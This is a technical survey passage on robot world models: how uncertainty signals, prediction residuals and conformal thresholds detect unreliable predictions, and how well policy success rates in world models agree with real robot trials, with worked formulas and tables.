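With $m = 10$ mm, $L_F = 2$ mm and $\epsilon_0 = 1$ mm, the error exceeds 15 mm once the steering differs from the familiar command by more than 2 degrees. Suppose an alarm sounds when the predicted state is too far from familiar ones, and that at the familiar command this distance is 12 mm below the threshold. The prediction moves only 2 mm per degree, so the alarm can't sound before 6 degrees. Every command between 2 and 6 degrees away therefore produces an error above 15 mm without setting off the alarm.

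This is the same weakness that produces success bias. If a model shows an object being lifted after the gripper missed it, the predicted scene looks familiar, so a monitor that checks only that scene will not flag the error.

The team added a training term that penalises the model if its prediction hardly changes with the command in well-covered states. They tested it on a real robot driving at half a metre per second, with a model trained on an hour of collision-free data. A random policy chose the commands, and the system replaced those that the warning signal rejected. In 50 trials for each version, adding the term raised the share without a collision from 15% to 75% when the signal was ensemble disagreement, and from 90% to 100% when it was an estimate of how common a predicted state is in the training data. The two signals were used in different kinds of filter, so their results aren't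 directly comparable. The term makes unfamiliar commands easier to detect, but it doesn't make the predictions for them correct.

### Learning doubt from evidence

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, changed the model's output instead of adding a separate signal. Many latent models describe the next state with a set of categories and give each category a probability. A probability of 99% looks the same whether it rests on a thousand recordings or none. Their method, LucidWM, makes the network output an amount of evidence for each category. If $S$ is the total evidence and $W$ is a constant, which they set to 2, the doubt about a step is

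$$u = \frac{W}{W+S}$$

The doubt is 1% with 198 units of evidence, 50% with 2 units, and 100% with none. Training pushes the evidence towards zero, so the evidence stays high only where recorded transitions support it.

LucidWM also multiplies the trust in successive steps, so a doubt of 5% at every step leaves about 36% of the original trust after 20 steps. A single step with 50% doubt roughly halves the trust in every later step, even if the rollout returns to a familiar scene. This partly addresses the problem that Berger and colleagues found, but it doesn't help much when doubt stays low from the start and the error grows anyway.

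The team tested LucidWM on four existing world models and compared it with seventeen other signals. In one test, they opened a sealed door in a simulated maze and checked whether each signal was higher in the new room than in the rest of the maze. LucidWM scored 0.77 to 0.96, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A full ensemble, run on only one of the models, scored 0.21, meaning its signal was usually lower in the new room. An ensemble of small latent networks scored 0.33 on two models, 0.59 on a third and 0.83 on the fourth. The new room had the same walls as the rest of the maze, and the models predicted it confidently.

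Another test replaced the actions in a rollout with random ones and measured how much each signal rose. With DreamerV3 and a simulated walker, LucidWM's uncertainty signal rose by 30% and the small ensemble's disagreement by 4%. With a different world model, OC-STORM, the uncertainty signal rose to 5.6 times its original level and the disagreement to 4.2 times, so ensembles don't always fail. The size of the rise is a rough measure, because it doesn't show how much the normal and disturbed readings overlap.

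In one pair of runs in one maze with a repainted dead end, an agent that turned back when its doubt stayed high reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362. In another test, discarding the 20% of predicted steps with the lowest trust removed about as much error as discarding the steps furthest ahead. Trust did better only when the team compared steps equally far ahead, where it removed up to 23% of the error.

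### How the two sides fit together

Hansen and Wang's results look much more encouraging than the others, but they measure something different. Hansen and Wang asked which of many short sequences a model predicts badly, across 200 tasks it had trained on, whereas Berger and colleagues asked whether a signal tracks the error as one rollout continues. A signal can separate easy sequences from hard ones and still track the error less well by step 40. Neither study tested the other's signal, and Wen and colleagues' comparison of seventeen signals included none of Hansen and Wang's three.

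The maze result is harder to reconcile with the hopeful view, because the ensembles failed as soon as the agent saw the room. The experiment tested a new arrangement of familiar parts, which a warehouse robot also encounters every day. Of these experiments, only the obstacle avoidance by Yu and colleagues used a physical robot, and none involved grasping a real object.

A warning signal is probably most useful on the real image and the first few predicted steps. The monitor should keep the highest reading in a rollout, because a later low reading may only mean that the prediction has drifted towards something that resembles the training data. A low signal does not justify extending the prediction horizon beyond the length the developer has tested.

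### Confidence for each part of the picture

A single uncertainty score for a whole scene doesn't show which part the model is unsure about, such as a cup or the curtain behind it. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) added a small network to a robot video model. For each small part of each frame, the network predicts a confidence, which is the probability that the error there is below a chosen limit.

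The network learns to state its confidence in each part of a frame through a scoring rule whose average penalty is lowest when the stated confidence matches the true rate of accuracy. In one version, the penalty is $(q-y)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 if that part of the frame turned out accurate and 0 if not. If such parts are accurate 70% of the time, a confidence of 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, while a confidence of 1 gives 0.30. After this training, the confidence was well calibrated on held-out recordings from the same datasets, meaning that about 80% of the parts given 80% confidence were accurate.

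A well-calibrated network can still fail to flag errors. If 90% of all parts are accurate, a network that always gives 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated but never flags an error. The correlation between confidence and error is therefore also worth checking. It was weak, at −0.37 for the version with a fixed error limit and −0.17 for the version with an adjustable one. These figures are for small patches, which are harder to rank than whole sequences, so they don't show that the method is worse than Hansen and Wang's signals.

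The team also recorded 50 movements of a real robot arm in unfamiliar conditions, ten each with new backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects and decorations on the gripper. They report that low confidence picked out the hallucinated areas. But they chose decorations that did not noticeably change how the arm moved, so the test covers changes in appearance but not in physics. The mathematical guarantee of calibration holds only within the training data. The confidence map can also lose track of a doubtful object once the frames that showed it drop out of the model's memory.

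### Comparing the prediction with what happened

The monitor can detect changed physics only after the robot acts. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, demonstrated this with a simulated car that steers around obstacles. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The change could not be detected from the image or the steering command.

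Ensemble disagreement stayed low everywhere, including in the slippery zone, because all the networks had learned the old speed. The monitor that worked used the residual, which is the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the encoder inferred from the next real image:

$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat{z}_t \rVert_2$$

The residual rose as soon as the car entered the zone. The car avoided the obstacle with the safety filter that used the residual, but hit it with filters that relied on disagreement or on the consistency of their own safety estimates.

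The same method would work for a heavy mug. If the model predicts that a command will raise the mug by 40 mm and the camera shows 31 mm, the residual is 9 mm. Whether that should trigger an alarm depends on the residuals in normal lifts. The residual doesn't identify the cause, which could be the mug's weight, a slipping finger or a camera that somebody has knocked.

Residuals can also miss unfamiliar situations. If the encoder represents an unfamiliar object as a familiar one, the predicted and inferred states may agree while both are wrong. In the maze test by Wen and colleagues, one-step prediction error was no better than guessing at detecting the new room on one world model, and on the other three it was usually lower in the new room than in familiar ones. A plain new room may be easy to predict. It therefore helps to compare each residual with normal ones from the same phase of the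 task, since closing a robot's fingers always produces larger errors than moving its hand through the air.

The other limit is the delay before the first residual, which is 0.25 seconds for a model that predicts four steps a second. That is too long for the arm that needs 0.15 seconds to stop and will reach a person's hand in 0.4 seconds. Where the task allows, the robot can first make a small test movement, such as lifting the mug by a centimetre and checking the result before carrying it over a laptop.

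### Setting the alarm threshold

Every warning signal needs a threshold, and conformal prediction offers a simple way to choose one. The developer records $n$ normal runs that played no part in training and gives each a score, such as its highest reading. They then sort the scores from smallest to largest. To let a share $c$ of normal runs pass without an alarm, they set the threshold at the score with position

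$$k = \lceil (n+1)\,c \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 runs and a false-alarm rate of 5%, $c$ is 0.95 and $k = 200 \times 0.95 = 190$. The threshold is the 190th smallest score, and the alarm sounds when a new run exceeds it.

If the next run is normal, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It sets off the alarm only if it lands in the top ten, so there is a 5% chance of a false alarm. This works for any signal and any distribution of scores, but only if the new run comes from the same conditions as the other 199, so that the order of the runs carries no information.

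The 5% is an average over the possible sets of calibration runs. With one particular set of 199, the true rate will usually be between about 2% and 8%. A stricter alarm needs more runs, because the lowest rate the method can support with 199 is one in 200. A rate of one in 1,000 needs at least 999.

The developer also has to calibrate the false-alarm rate on whole runs, not single steps. A 5% rate per step would mean an average of 12 false alarms in a one-minute run of 240 steps. Even at 5% per run, an arm that does 1,000 runs a day would stop unnecessarily about 50 times a day.

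None of this limits the number of missed dangers. A monitor that ignores the camera and sounds an alarm at random in 5% of runs would meet the guarantee but miss 95% of the dangerous runs. Yu and colleagues say their own thresholds guarantee neither detection nor physical safety.

To measure how often the monitor misses danger, the developer needs dangerous runs, or safe imitations of them such as an overloaded mug above a soft mat. Suppose they record 19 of these and set the threshold just below the lowest score. By the same counting argument, a new run of that kind has at most a 1 in 20 chance of scoring below the threshold. If that threshold is far below the 190th normal score, no threshold on this signal will give both few false alarms and few misses. The result applies only to the kind of danger tested. A monitor that catches every overloaded mug may miss a worn gripper, so each kind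 of novelty needs its own runs.

The guarantee fails when conditions shift. Brighter lamps, for example, may raise every score and cause half the normal runs to set off the alarm. A new policy can have the same effect, because it takes the robot to different states. A shift that lowers the scores is more dangerous, because nobody notices when the alarm stops going off.

Cao and Bansal use a version that adjusts itself, called adaptive conformal inference. After each step it updates the target rate $\alpha_t$ from which it computes the next threshold:

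$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the desired rate, $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the residual exceeded the threshold and 0 if it didn't. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, each step above the threshold lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0095, which raises the threshold, and each other step raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005. Over a long period, the share of steps above the threshold approaches 5% however the conditions change. With these settings, though, the share is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of 5% only after about 10,000 steps, or 42 minutes at four steps a second.

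An adaptive threshold like this can miss a lasting fault if it is used as an alarm. If the gripper wears out and the residuals stay high, the threshold rises until only 5% of them exceed it, so the alarm mostly stops even though the gripper is still worn. Cao and Bansal avoid this by using the threshold as a margin of error. As it rises, the safety filter becomes more cautious, up to a fixed cap. A developer who wants an alarm should also keep a fixed threshold, or watch the adaptive one for a lasting rise.

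### Collecting data to close the gaps

An alarm also shows where the training data are sparse. The easiest response is to sample the existing data more evenly. In Hansen and Wang's dataset, the 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%. After further training that drew equally from every task, with no new recordings, the shuffle ratio rose by 0.29 and rollouts improved by 0.88 decibels on average. In robot arm data, the half-second in which the fingers close may be just as underrepresented.

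If the recordings don't contain the situation, the robot has to collect new ones. Hansen and Wang used their round-trip signal to choose which ones to collect. The world model predicted the results of many candidate movements, and the system carried out the one with the highest signal, replanning every 16 steps. They collected 50 recordings this way for each of the ten new tasks and compared them with 50 from other sources. The table shows how much better the model's rollouts were after retraining than a prediction that just repeats the last frame, and how well a planner then scored on a scale from 0 to 1.

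| New data for each task | Rollout gain | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| Robot sends no commands | +0.7 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Chosen by the warning signal | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.0 dB | 0.390 |

The paper points out that the data chosen by the signal brought the planner to 90% of the score it reached with expert data. The planner started at 0.276, and the chosen data improved its score by 57% as much as expert data did. By either measure, the result is useful for a method that needs no expert.

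Retraining on random actions improved the predictions by about 15 decibels but lowered the planning score. This may be another case of objective mismatch, since random movements rarely reach the states that matter for the task. The planner also starts its search from a policy that imitates recorded actions, and retraining on random ones may have made that policy worse. Chance may also have contributed, because each score is based on three attempts per task. On ten tasks from the original training data, the mixture of all sources scored 0.308 and recordings without any commands scored 0.316, which is hard to explain except as noise.

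Retraining also has to include the part of the model that causes the errors. Hansen and Wang retrained only the dynamics model on random actions and left the encoder unchanged. Rollouts on the new tasks were still 11.3 decibels worse than a repeated frame, because the dynamics model was learning from scenes that the encoder had already misrepresented.

These experiments ran in simulators, where a robot can safely seek out the situations its model predicts worst. A real arm may well collide with something during such a search, so it needs limits on speed and reach like those in PlayWorld.

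New recordings may not be enough to handle a change in physics. If an empty mug and a mug full of sand look identical, the model also needs an input that differs between them, such as a force reading from the robot's wrist or a few frames from the start of the lift.

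## Comparing robot policies in the model and in the real world

Tests of prediction horizons, missed grasps and unfamiliar scenes show where a world model goes wrong, but not whether the better of two policies would also score higher in the model. To find that out, a developer has to run the same policies in the model and on the real robot and compare the results. If the results agree for a varied set of policies, the developer has some reason to trust the model's results for a new policy.

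### Running the same test twice

The tests in the model and on the robot should begin from the same scenes. Before each real trial, the developer saves the image from every camera and the positions of the robot's joints, and later starts a rollout in the model from them. Otherwise, success rates may differ only because the real table was more cluttered. The instruction, the time limit and the version of the policy also have to match. On the robot, alternating between policies is better than finishing all the trials of one before starting the next, because a change in the light or a worn gripper pad then affects them all about equally.

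Each policy has to run in closed loop in the model. Replaying the robot's recorded commands is easier, but those commands reveal part of the real outcome. If the real gripper missed the cup, the policy probably reached again, and the model receives that second reach as input. A new policy has no recorded commands, so a replay doesn't test the model the way the developer will use it.

The judge should apply a written definition of success without knowing which policy is acting or how the matching trial ended. A judge who expects the newest policy to win may be lenient when it leaves a cup half off the shelf. It may be impossible to hide which videos are generated, because they often look different from real ones, but the same judge can still score both.

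The developer should also repeat some of the real trials from the same scenes. Two runs of the same policy will differ by chance, so even a perfect model could match a real run only about as well as a second real run does.

### Four measures of agreement

Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$ and $P_i$ the rate in the model, for $n$ policies. Most papers report the Pearson correlation:

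$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(P_i-\bar P)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2 \, \sum_i (P_i-\bar P)^2}}$$

It equals 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 if there is no linear relation. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of rates. Without ties, this simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the policy's real rank and its rank in the model.

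Neither measure takes into account how much a wrong ranking costs. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) does:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_j \; \lvert R_i - R_j\rvert \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(P_i < P_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the model puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula finds the wrongly ordered partner with the largest real difference, and then averages these differences. The best value is 0. The fourth measure, mean absolute error, is the average distance between predicted and real rates:

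$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lvert P_i - R_i\rvert$$

The table compares three invented models on four policies.

| | A | B | C | D | $r$ | $\rho$ | MMRV | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success rate | 80% | 70% | 60% | 40% | | | | |
| Model 1 adds 15 points to every rate | 95% | 85% | 75% | 55% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 15 points |
| Model 2 shows 55% of failures as successes | 91% | 87% | 82% | 73% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 21 points |
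| Model 3 swaps the two best policies | 72% | 78% | 60% | 40% | 0.93 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 4 points |

The first two models predict success rates that correlate perfectly with the real ones but are badly wrong. Model 2 has the success bias that replayed failures can reveal. If it predicts success for the same fraction $b$ of every policy's failures, a policy with a real success rate of $p$ has a predicted rate of $p + b(1-p)$. This is linear in $p$, so the correlation stays at 1 until $b$ reaches 1, when the model predicts a 100% success rate for every policy. A developer who quoted Model 2's figures would promise a 73% success rate for a policy that succeeds in 40% of real attempts.

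Model 3 has the lowest correlation and by far the smallest error. It is also the only model that would lead the developer to ship the wrong policy, which succeeds ten percentage points less often in the real world than the best one. So someone who needs to estimate a success rate should look at the mean absolute error, and someone who needs to pick the best policy should look at the real success lost by following the model's choice. MMRV comes close to measuring that loss, but it shrinks as correctly ranked policies are added. The same swap among eight policies, with no other mistakes, would give an MMRV of 0.025.

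### Strong results from several teams

In one of the largest tests, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, 2025) adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict what four cameras on a two-armed robot would show, given the robot's future poses. They ran eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. The test covered 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some instructions had typing errors or were in another language. People judged each eight-second rollout as a success or a failure.

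The model ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones. The predicted rates were lower than the real ones, which is the opposite of success bias.

The team also tested whether the model could predict the effect of changing the scene. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, then built the same scenes in reality. Together, the two sets of tests took more than 1,600 real trials. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that soft toys would matter least and an unfamiliar object most, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. With only four kinds of change, though, that correlation could easily be due to chance. All five policies in this test had low success rates when the robot had to handle an unfamiliar object, so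 they were harder to rank.

The videos also gave clues about why a policy failed. In one, the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl, but the policy reached for a more familiar object, a banana. This mistake suggested what kind of training data the policy lacked, which a success rate alone would not have shown.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher correlation. Its model, HF-WM, was trained on human videos and on altered robot commands meant to cause failures. The paper compares real and predicted success in the same 540 sessions, 90 for each of six general-purpose policies from a public leaderboard. GPT-5 judged the generated videos. The correlation was 0.983 and the MMRV was 0.002. The MMRV would be that small if, for example, the model gave the same success rate to two policies that really differed by one session in 90.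 However, the model received each policy's sequence of actions along with the first image, so the test was open-loop: the policies apparently didn't react to the predicted images. The actions may also have contained clues to what really happened.

*WoVR+* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 and a Spearman correlation of 0.94 between success rates in the model and on the robot, for two policies on three tasks. The team ran each policy on each task 120 times in the model and 120 times on the robot, starting from the same images. The 720 real trials make the real success rates fairly precise, but the correlations are calculated from only six points, from two policies.

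Runway, which makes video generators, reported a correlation of 0.95 for eight policies in its own test. WorldArena, a pipeline presented at the ICML conference in 2026 and distinct from the benchmark of the same name, had a correlation of 0.989, also for eight policies.

An earlier paper, *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), suggests that the direction of a model's bias can depend on the policy. It compared success estimates from one model, trained on recordings from many robots, with those from a conventional simulator. The model ranked the policies in the same order as the simulator, but it underestimated success for actions like those in its training data and overestimated it for unfamiliar ones. This could mislead a developer comparing an old policy with a new one, because the old policy often supplied the training data and the new policy behaves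 differently. If the old policy really succeeds in 70% of attempts and the new one in 65%, underestimating the old by 5 points and overestimating the new by 5 would reverse their order. The later version of the project, *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), used policies for real robots. It reports a high correlation between the model's estimates and real success rates, and correct rankings across policy versions, sizes and training stages.

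### What a correlation from eight policies can establish

A correlation from eight policies is a rough estimate, however many trials stand behind each success rate. The usual way to calculate its uncertainty is Fisher's transformation:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For $r = 0.95$ and $n = 8$, $z$ is 1.83 and its standard error is 0.447. The 95% interval for $z$ is $1.83 \pm 1.96 \times 0.447$, or 0.96 to 2.71. Converting both ends back gives a correlation between 0.74 and 0.99.

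HF-WM's correlation of 0.983, from six policies, has a confidence interval of 0.85 to 0.998. The correlation in the PlayWorld tests was lower, at 0.88, but it came from 18 policies and has an interval of 0.70 to 0.95. The lower end of that interval is close to the lower end for the correlation of 0.95 from eight policies.

The formula assumes that the policies are an independent random sample from some larger population. Eight snapshots of one policy during training hardly meet this assumption, and neither do two policies tested on three tasks. The interval also gives no information about a ninth policy of a different type.

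The choice of policies can change the result even more. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$ and are unrelated to the real success rates, whose standard deviation is $\sigma_R$. The correlation to expect is then about

$$r \approx \frac{\sigma_R}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

If the policies range from poor to excellent, with $\sigma_R = 25$ points, a model with errors of 8 points has a correlation of 0.95. If the policies are about equally good, with $\sigma_R = 4$ points, the same model has a correlation of 0.45. Developers usually have to choose between candidates that are close together, so a correlation from a set that includes half-trained policies overstates how well the model can compare them.

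### Much weaker agreement on single tasks

*WorldFailBench* (October 2026) reports far less favourable results. Its main experiment used a conventional simulator, RoboTwin, as the reference environment, with 20 tasks for a two-armed robot. Five policies, acting in closed loop from matching scenes, attempted each task 50 times in the simulator and 50 times in each of seven world models. For each task, the team calculated the correlation between the policies' success rates in the simulator and in the world models, then averaged the results.

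| Evaluator | Average correlation within a task |
|---|---|
| Simulator, repeated run | 0.942 |
| DW05 | 0.597 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 |
| A2World | 0.043 |
| BWM | 0.039 |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | −0.083 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 |

The repeated run shows that chance explains little of the gap. If we treat the tasks as independent, random guessing would usually score between about −0.2 and 0.2, and four of the seven models scored in that range. DreamDojo's result is especially surprising because Gao and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.995 when they compared versions of one policy packing fruit.

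These results also call for caution because the reference was a simulator rather than a robot, and the benchmark's team had to adapt the models to it. The scores are for complete systems, including those adaptations, so the underlying network may not be the cause of a poor score. The repeated run also doesn't include judging errors, because the simulator's built-in test determined success both times, whereas judges had to score the models' videos.

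### Why both kinds of result can be right

The high correlations and the low ones often answer different questions. Consider two invented policies on three tasks of different difficulty:

| | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A, real | 85% | 50% | 20% |
| Policy B, real | 95% | 60% | 30% |
| Policy A, in the model | 95% | 60% | 30% |
| Policy B, in the model | 85% | 50% | 20% |

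The model picks the wrong policy on every task, yet the correlation over all six points is 0.93 because the model correctly predicts which tasks are hard. The correlation of 0.97 in *WoVR+* also comes from six points of this kind. Its Spearman correlation of 0.94 corresponds to one swapped pair of neighbours in the ranking. The swap matters only if those neighbours are the two policies on one task, since the model then chose the wrong policy for that task. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the swapped neighbours belong to the same task.

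Averaging over tasks can also make a model look better, and in this case the improvement is real. Suppose the policies' true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the gaps between policies are the same on every task, and the model's errors on each task have a standard deviation of 20 points. The correlation between predicted and true success rates on a single task will be about 0.45. If the errors are independent across tasks, averaging over 20 tasks reduces them to 4.5 points and raises the correlation to 0.91. Choromanski and colleagues and Tu and colleagues compared success rates averaged over many scenes, while *WorldFailBench* looked at one task at a time, so the same model could do well in the first two studies' tests and poorly in *WorldFailBench*.

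The studies also used different models, robots and policies. The Veo rollouts lasted eight seconds, whereas one of the *WorldFailBench* tasks has eight stages. Tu and colleagues apparently fixed the actions in advance. Most of the high figures come from teams that tested their own models. Nobody has yet run the different models through both kinds of test, so it is hard to say how much each difference affects the results.

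The evidence a developer needs depends on whether the decision concerns an average or a single task. A developer choosing one policy to pack thirty products in a warehouse can use the average over all thirty. But choosing the policy that handles wine glasses better requires knowing how well the model's results agree with real-world results for wine glasses, and a high correlation over the whole range of tasks is weak evidence of that.

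### The right outcome for the wrong reason

Developers also watch failures to learn what to fix. A policy can fail in both the model and the reference environment, but for different reasons. In one example from *WorldFailBench*, a robot is collecting clothes. In the reference environment it grasps the cloth and drops it, while in the model it tries to pick up the basket. A developer who watched only the model would work on the robot's choice of target when the problem was its grip.

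To measure this, two experts sorted the failures into planning failures, where the policy chose the wrong target or order of steps, and execution failures, where it attempted the right step but failed. The models' frequencies for these two types were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. For the repeated simulator run, the difference was 6.1 points.

The experts also recorded the stage at which each attempt first went decisively wrong. Even DW05, the model with the best success-rate correlation, predicted this very poorly. Its correlation across policies for failures at a given stage was 0.052, compared with 0.903 for the repeated run, and no model exceeded 0.095. In a task of sorting blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of reference attempts and while placing it in 16%. In DreamDojo, those figures were 6% and 46%. Anyone who used these rollouts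 to decide which new demonstrations to record would have spent most of the effort on placing the block, although the policy failed far more often while grasping it.

### Small changes that make a policy fail

A policy that works reliably can start to fail when someone turns a bottle by 20 degrees. The conditions at which it starts to fail form its failure boundary, which a developer needs to know to specify where the policy can operate.

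*WorldFailBench* looked for such boundaries by changing the position, orientation or size of one object in steps and running the policy ten times at each step. It kept 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions in RoboTwin whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. It then measured the reference success rates again with new random seeds, because when pairs are chosen for a large difference, part of that difference may be due to chance. Finally, it ran the same policy ten times per condition in each of the seven models.

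In 400 of the 420 comparisons (95.2%), the model understated how much the scene change affected success. In one case, a policy's success rate at adjusting a bottle fell from 100% to 0% when the bottle's angle changed from −60 to −80 degrees. Two models predicted a drop of 20 percentage points, one predicted no change, and the other four predicted an improvement.

The figure of 95.2% partly reflects how the team chose the pairs. Every pair had a large real difference, which left far more room to understate it than to overstate it, and a fall from 100% to 0% can't be overstated at all. The test therefore doesn't show how often the models would predict a drop where none exists. The direction of the predicted change is better evidence. The best model for each kind of change got the direction right in 68.5% of pairs for position, 59.0% for orientation and 75.8% for size, compared with 95% to 100%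 for the repeated run. The best model varied with the kind of change. Ctrl-World was best on size but got the direction right in only 35.9% of the orientation pairs, where a predicted tie also counted as wrong.

These results limit what a developer can conclude from searching for dangerous behaviour inside a model. Choromanski and colleagues did this kind of search, called red teaming, by adding hazards to images of a table. When the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!", the gripper touched a person's hand in the predicted video. In another scene, the robot closed a laptop without first removing the scissors. The team reproduced these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

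A danger found this way is valuable even if the model is often wrong, because a careful real-world test can confirm it, and a false alarm wastes only the time spent on that test. But if the model tends to understate the effect of changes in the scene, a long search that finds no dangerous rollout is weak evidence that the policy is safe.

### Errors made by the judge

A policy's success rate in a world model depends on who or what judges success, as well as on the model. Human judges are slow and expensive, so many teams use a vision-language model instead. *RLVR-World* (2025) first tried automatic judging when evaluating four policies on opening and closing drawers, but switched to human annotators because the automatic verdicts were unreliable. With human judging, the success rates in the world models were closer to the real ones than those in hand-built simulators.

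In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge and checked its verdicts against human labels for 48 real episodes. It recognised all 24 successes but marked 6 of the 24 failures as successes. Quevedo, Liang and Yang had found that GPT-4o very rarely made this mistake on recorded videos, so one judge's error rate doesn't necessarily apply to another judge or another set of tasks.

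A judge that scores failures as successes has the same effect as a world model with success bias, and the two errors compound. Suppose the model shows 20% of failures as successes, and the judge scores 25% of the remaining failures as successes. Only $0.8 \times 0.75 = 60\%$ of failures then count as failures, so a policy with a real success rate of 50% appears to have a rate of 70%.

If the developer knows the judge's error rates, they can correct for them. Let $s$ be the share of successes the judge accepts, $f$ the share of failures it accepts, and $q$ the share of all videos it accepts. The true share of videos that show success is

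$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

With $s = 1$, $f = 0.25$ and $q = 0.70$, this gives 60%. But 6 errors in 24 failures are compatible with a true error rate of about 12% to 45%, which would put the corrected value between 66% and 45%. The developer therefore needs many more than 24 labelled failures. They should also come from generated videos, because a judge that does well on real footage may make mistakes when an object melts or vanishes. The formula corrects only the judge's errors, so a success in the generated video still counts even if the policy would have failed in the real world.

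Like success bias in a world model, a judge's errors can reverse the ranking if they differ between policies. In the evaluation by Scardecchia and Yang, the judge received the first, middle and last frames of each rollout. A policy that drops the cup into the bowl from a height might look the same in those frames as one that sets it down gently. If success requires a gentle placement, the judge would then count drops as successes and score the first policy too high.

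A practical compromise is to have several models judge each video and let people settle the disagreements. In *WorldFailBench*, two vision-language models gave the same verdict on 90.1% of outcomes, and an expert decided the rest. People also checked a random sample of the matching verdicts and confirmed 97% of them. Experts therefore watch only a fraction of the videos, and the sample gives an estimate of how often both models make the same error.

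### Cheaper sampling can reverse a ranking

Comparing policies takes thousands of rollouts, so evaluators have a strong incentive to generate them faster. With a diffusion model, the easiest way is to use fewer denoising steps per frame. Scardecchia and Yang tested how this affects the evaluation results. They ran three policies, OpenVLA, Octo and RT-1-X, in closed loop on 17 tasks, with 30 rollouts per policy on each task, and compared the success rates with published ones from real robots.

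With ten steps per frame, a standard model had a correlation of 0.51 over all combinations of policy and task. With two steps, the correlation fell to 0.21, and the model ranked Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA is better in reality. Within each policy, the correlation across tasks changed by at most 0.14. The model therefore predicted which tasks were hard for a given policy about as well as before, but it could no longer be used to compare the policies, which was the purpose of the test.

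The fault was avoidable. Most video models make predictions in a latent code learned by an earlier network that was trained only to reproduce images. Scardecchia and Yang also trained that network to make the next code easy to predict from the current one and the action, and they let the decoder copy unchanged details from an earlier frame. Their model kept the correct ranking with two steps, and its correlation was 0.67 with two steps and 0.62 with ten. An alternative, in which the network learned to infer the action from two successive codes, scored 0.51 with two steps and 0.57 with ten.

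These figures come from a single training run per model. The pattern held when the team trained three of the models for twice as long. The correlation for the model trained only to reproduce images fell from 0.61 to 0.20, while the other two stayed at 0.60 or above. So the effect is probably real, at least for these three policies.

The results of a comparison therefore apply only to the sampling settings that the developer tested. The fast copy of DreamDojo, for example, would need its own comparison with real trials, as would any model after a software update that changes how it generates frames.

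### Image quality does not identify a good evaluator

Real trials are expensive, so developers want a cheaper way to predict which world model will compare policies well. Scardecchia and Yang measured both image quality and agreement with real robots for the same five models, which allows a small test of whether image quality can serve this purpose. In the table, lower is better for LPIPS, the Fréchet video distance (FVD) and the error in the next latent state.

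| What the image network learned | LPIPS | FVD | Latent error | $r$, 10 steps | $r$, 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General images only | 0.208 | 42.7 | 0.253 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Reproducing robot images | 0.194 | 39.1 | 0.232 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| The same, with an earlier frame as a guide | 0.176 | 36.0 | 0.212 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Also inferring the action | 0.160 | 33.2 | 0.155 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Also predicting the next code | 0.169 | 45.6 | 0.046 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

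The model with the worst FVD agreed best with the real robots. In the first three rows, both image scores improve from one model to the next, while agreement at ten steps gets slightly worse. With standard errors of 0.07 to 0.10, the differences at ten steps may be due to chance, but they don't support choosing an evaluator by its image quality.

The error in the next latent state is a better indicator. The two models with the lowest error are also the two that still work with two steps. Measuring it takes little computation, since it needs only recorded videos and one prediction for each. But five closely related models are too few to establish a rule, and a latent state can be easy to predict because it leaves out a detail that matters, such as whether the fingers touch the cup. A developer could use this error to decide which of several world models to try first, then run the policies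 in that model and on the robot.

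## How many real trials are still needed

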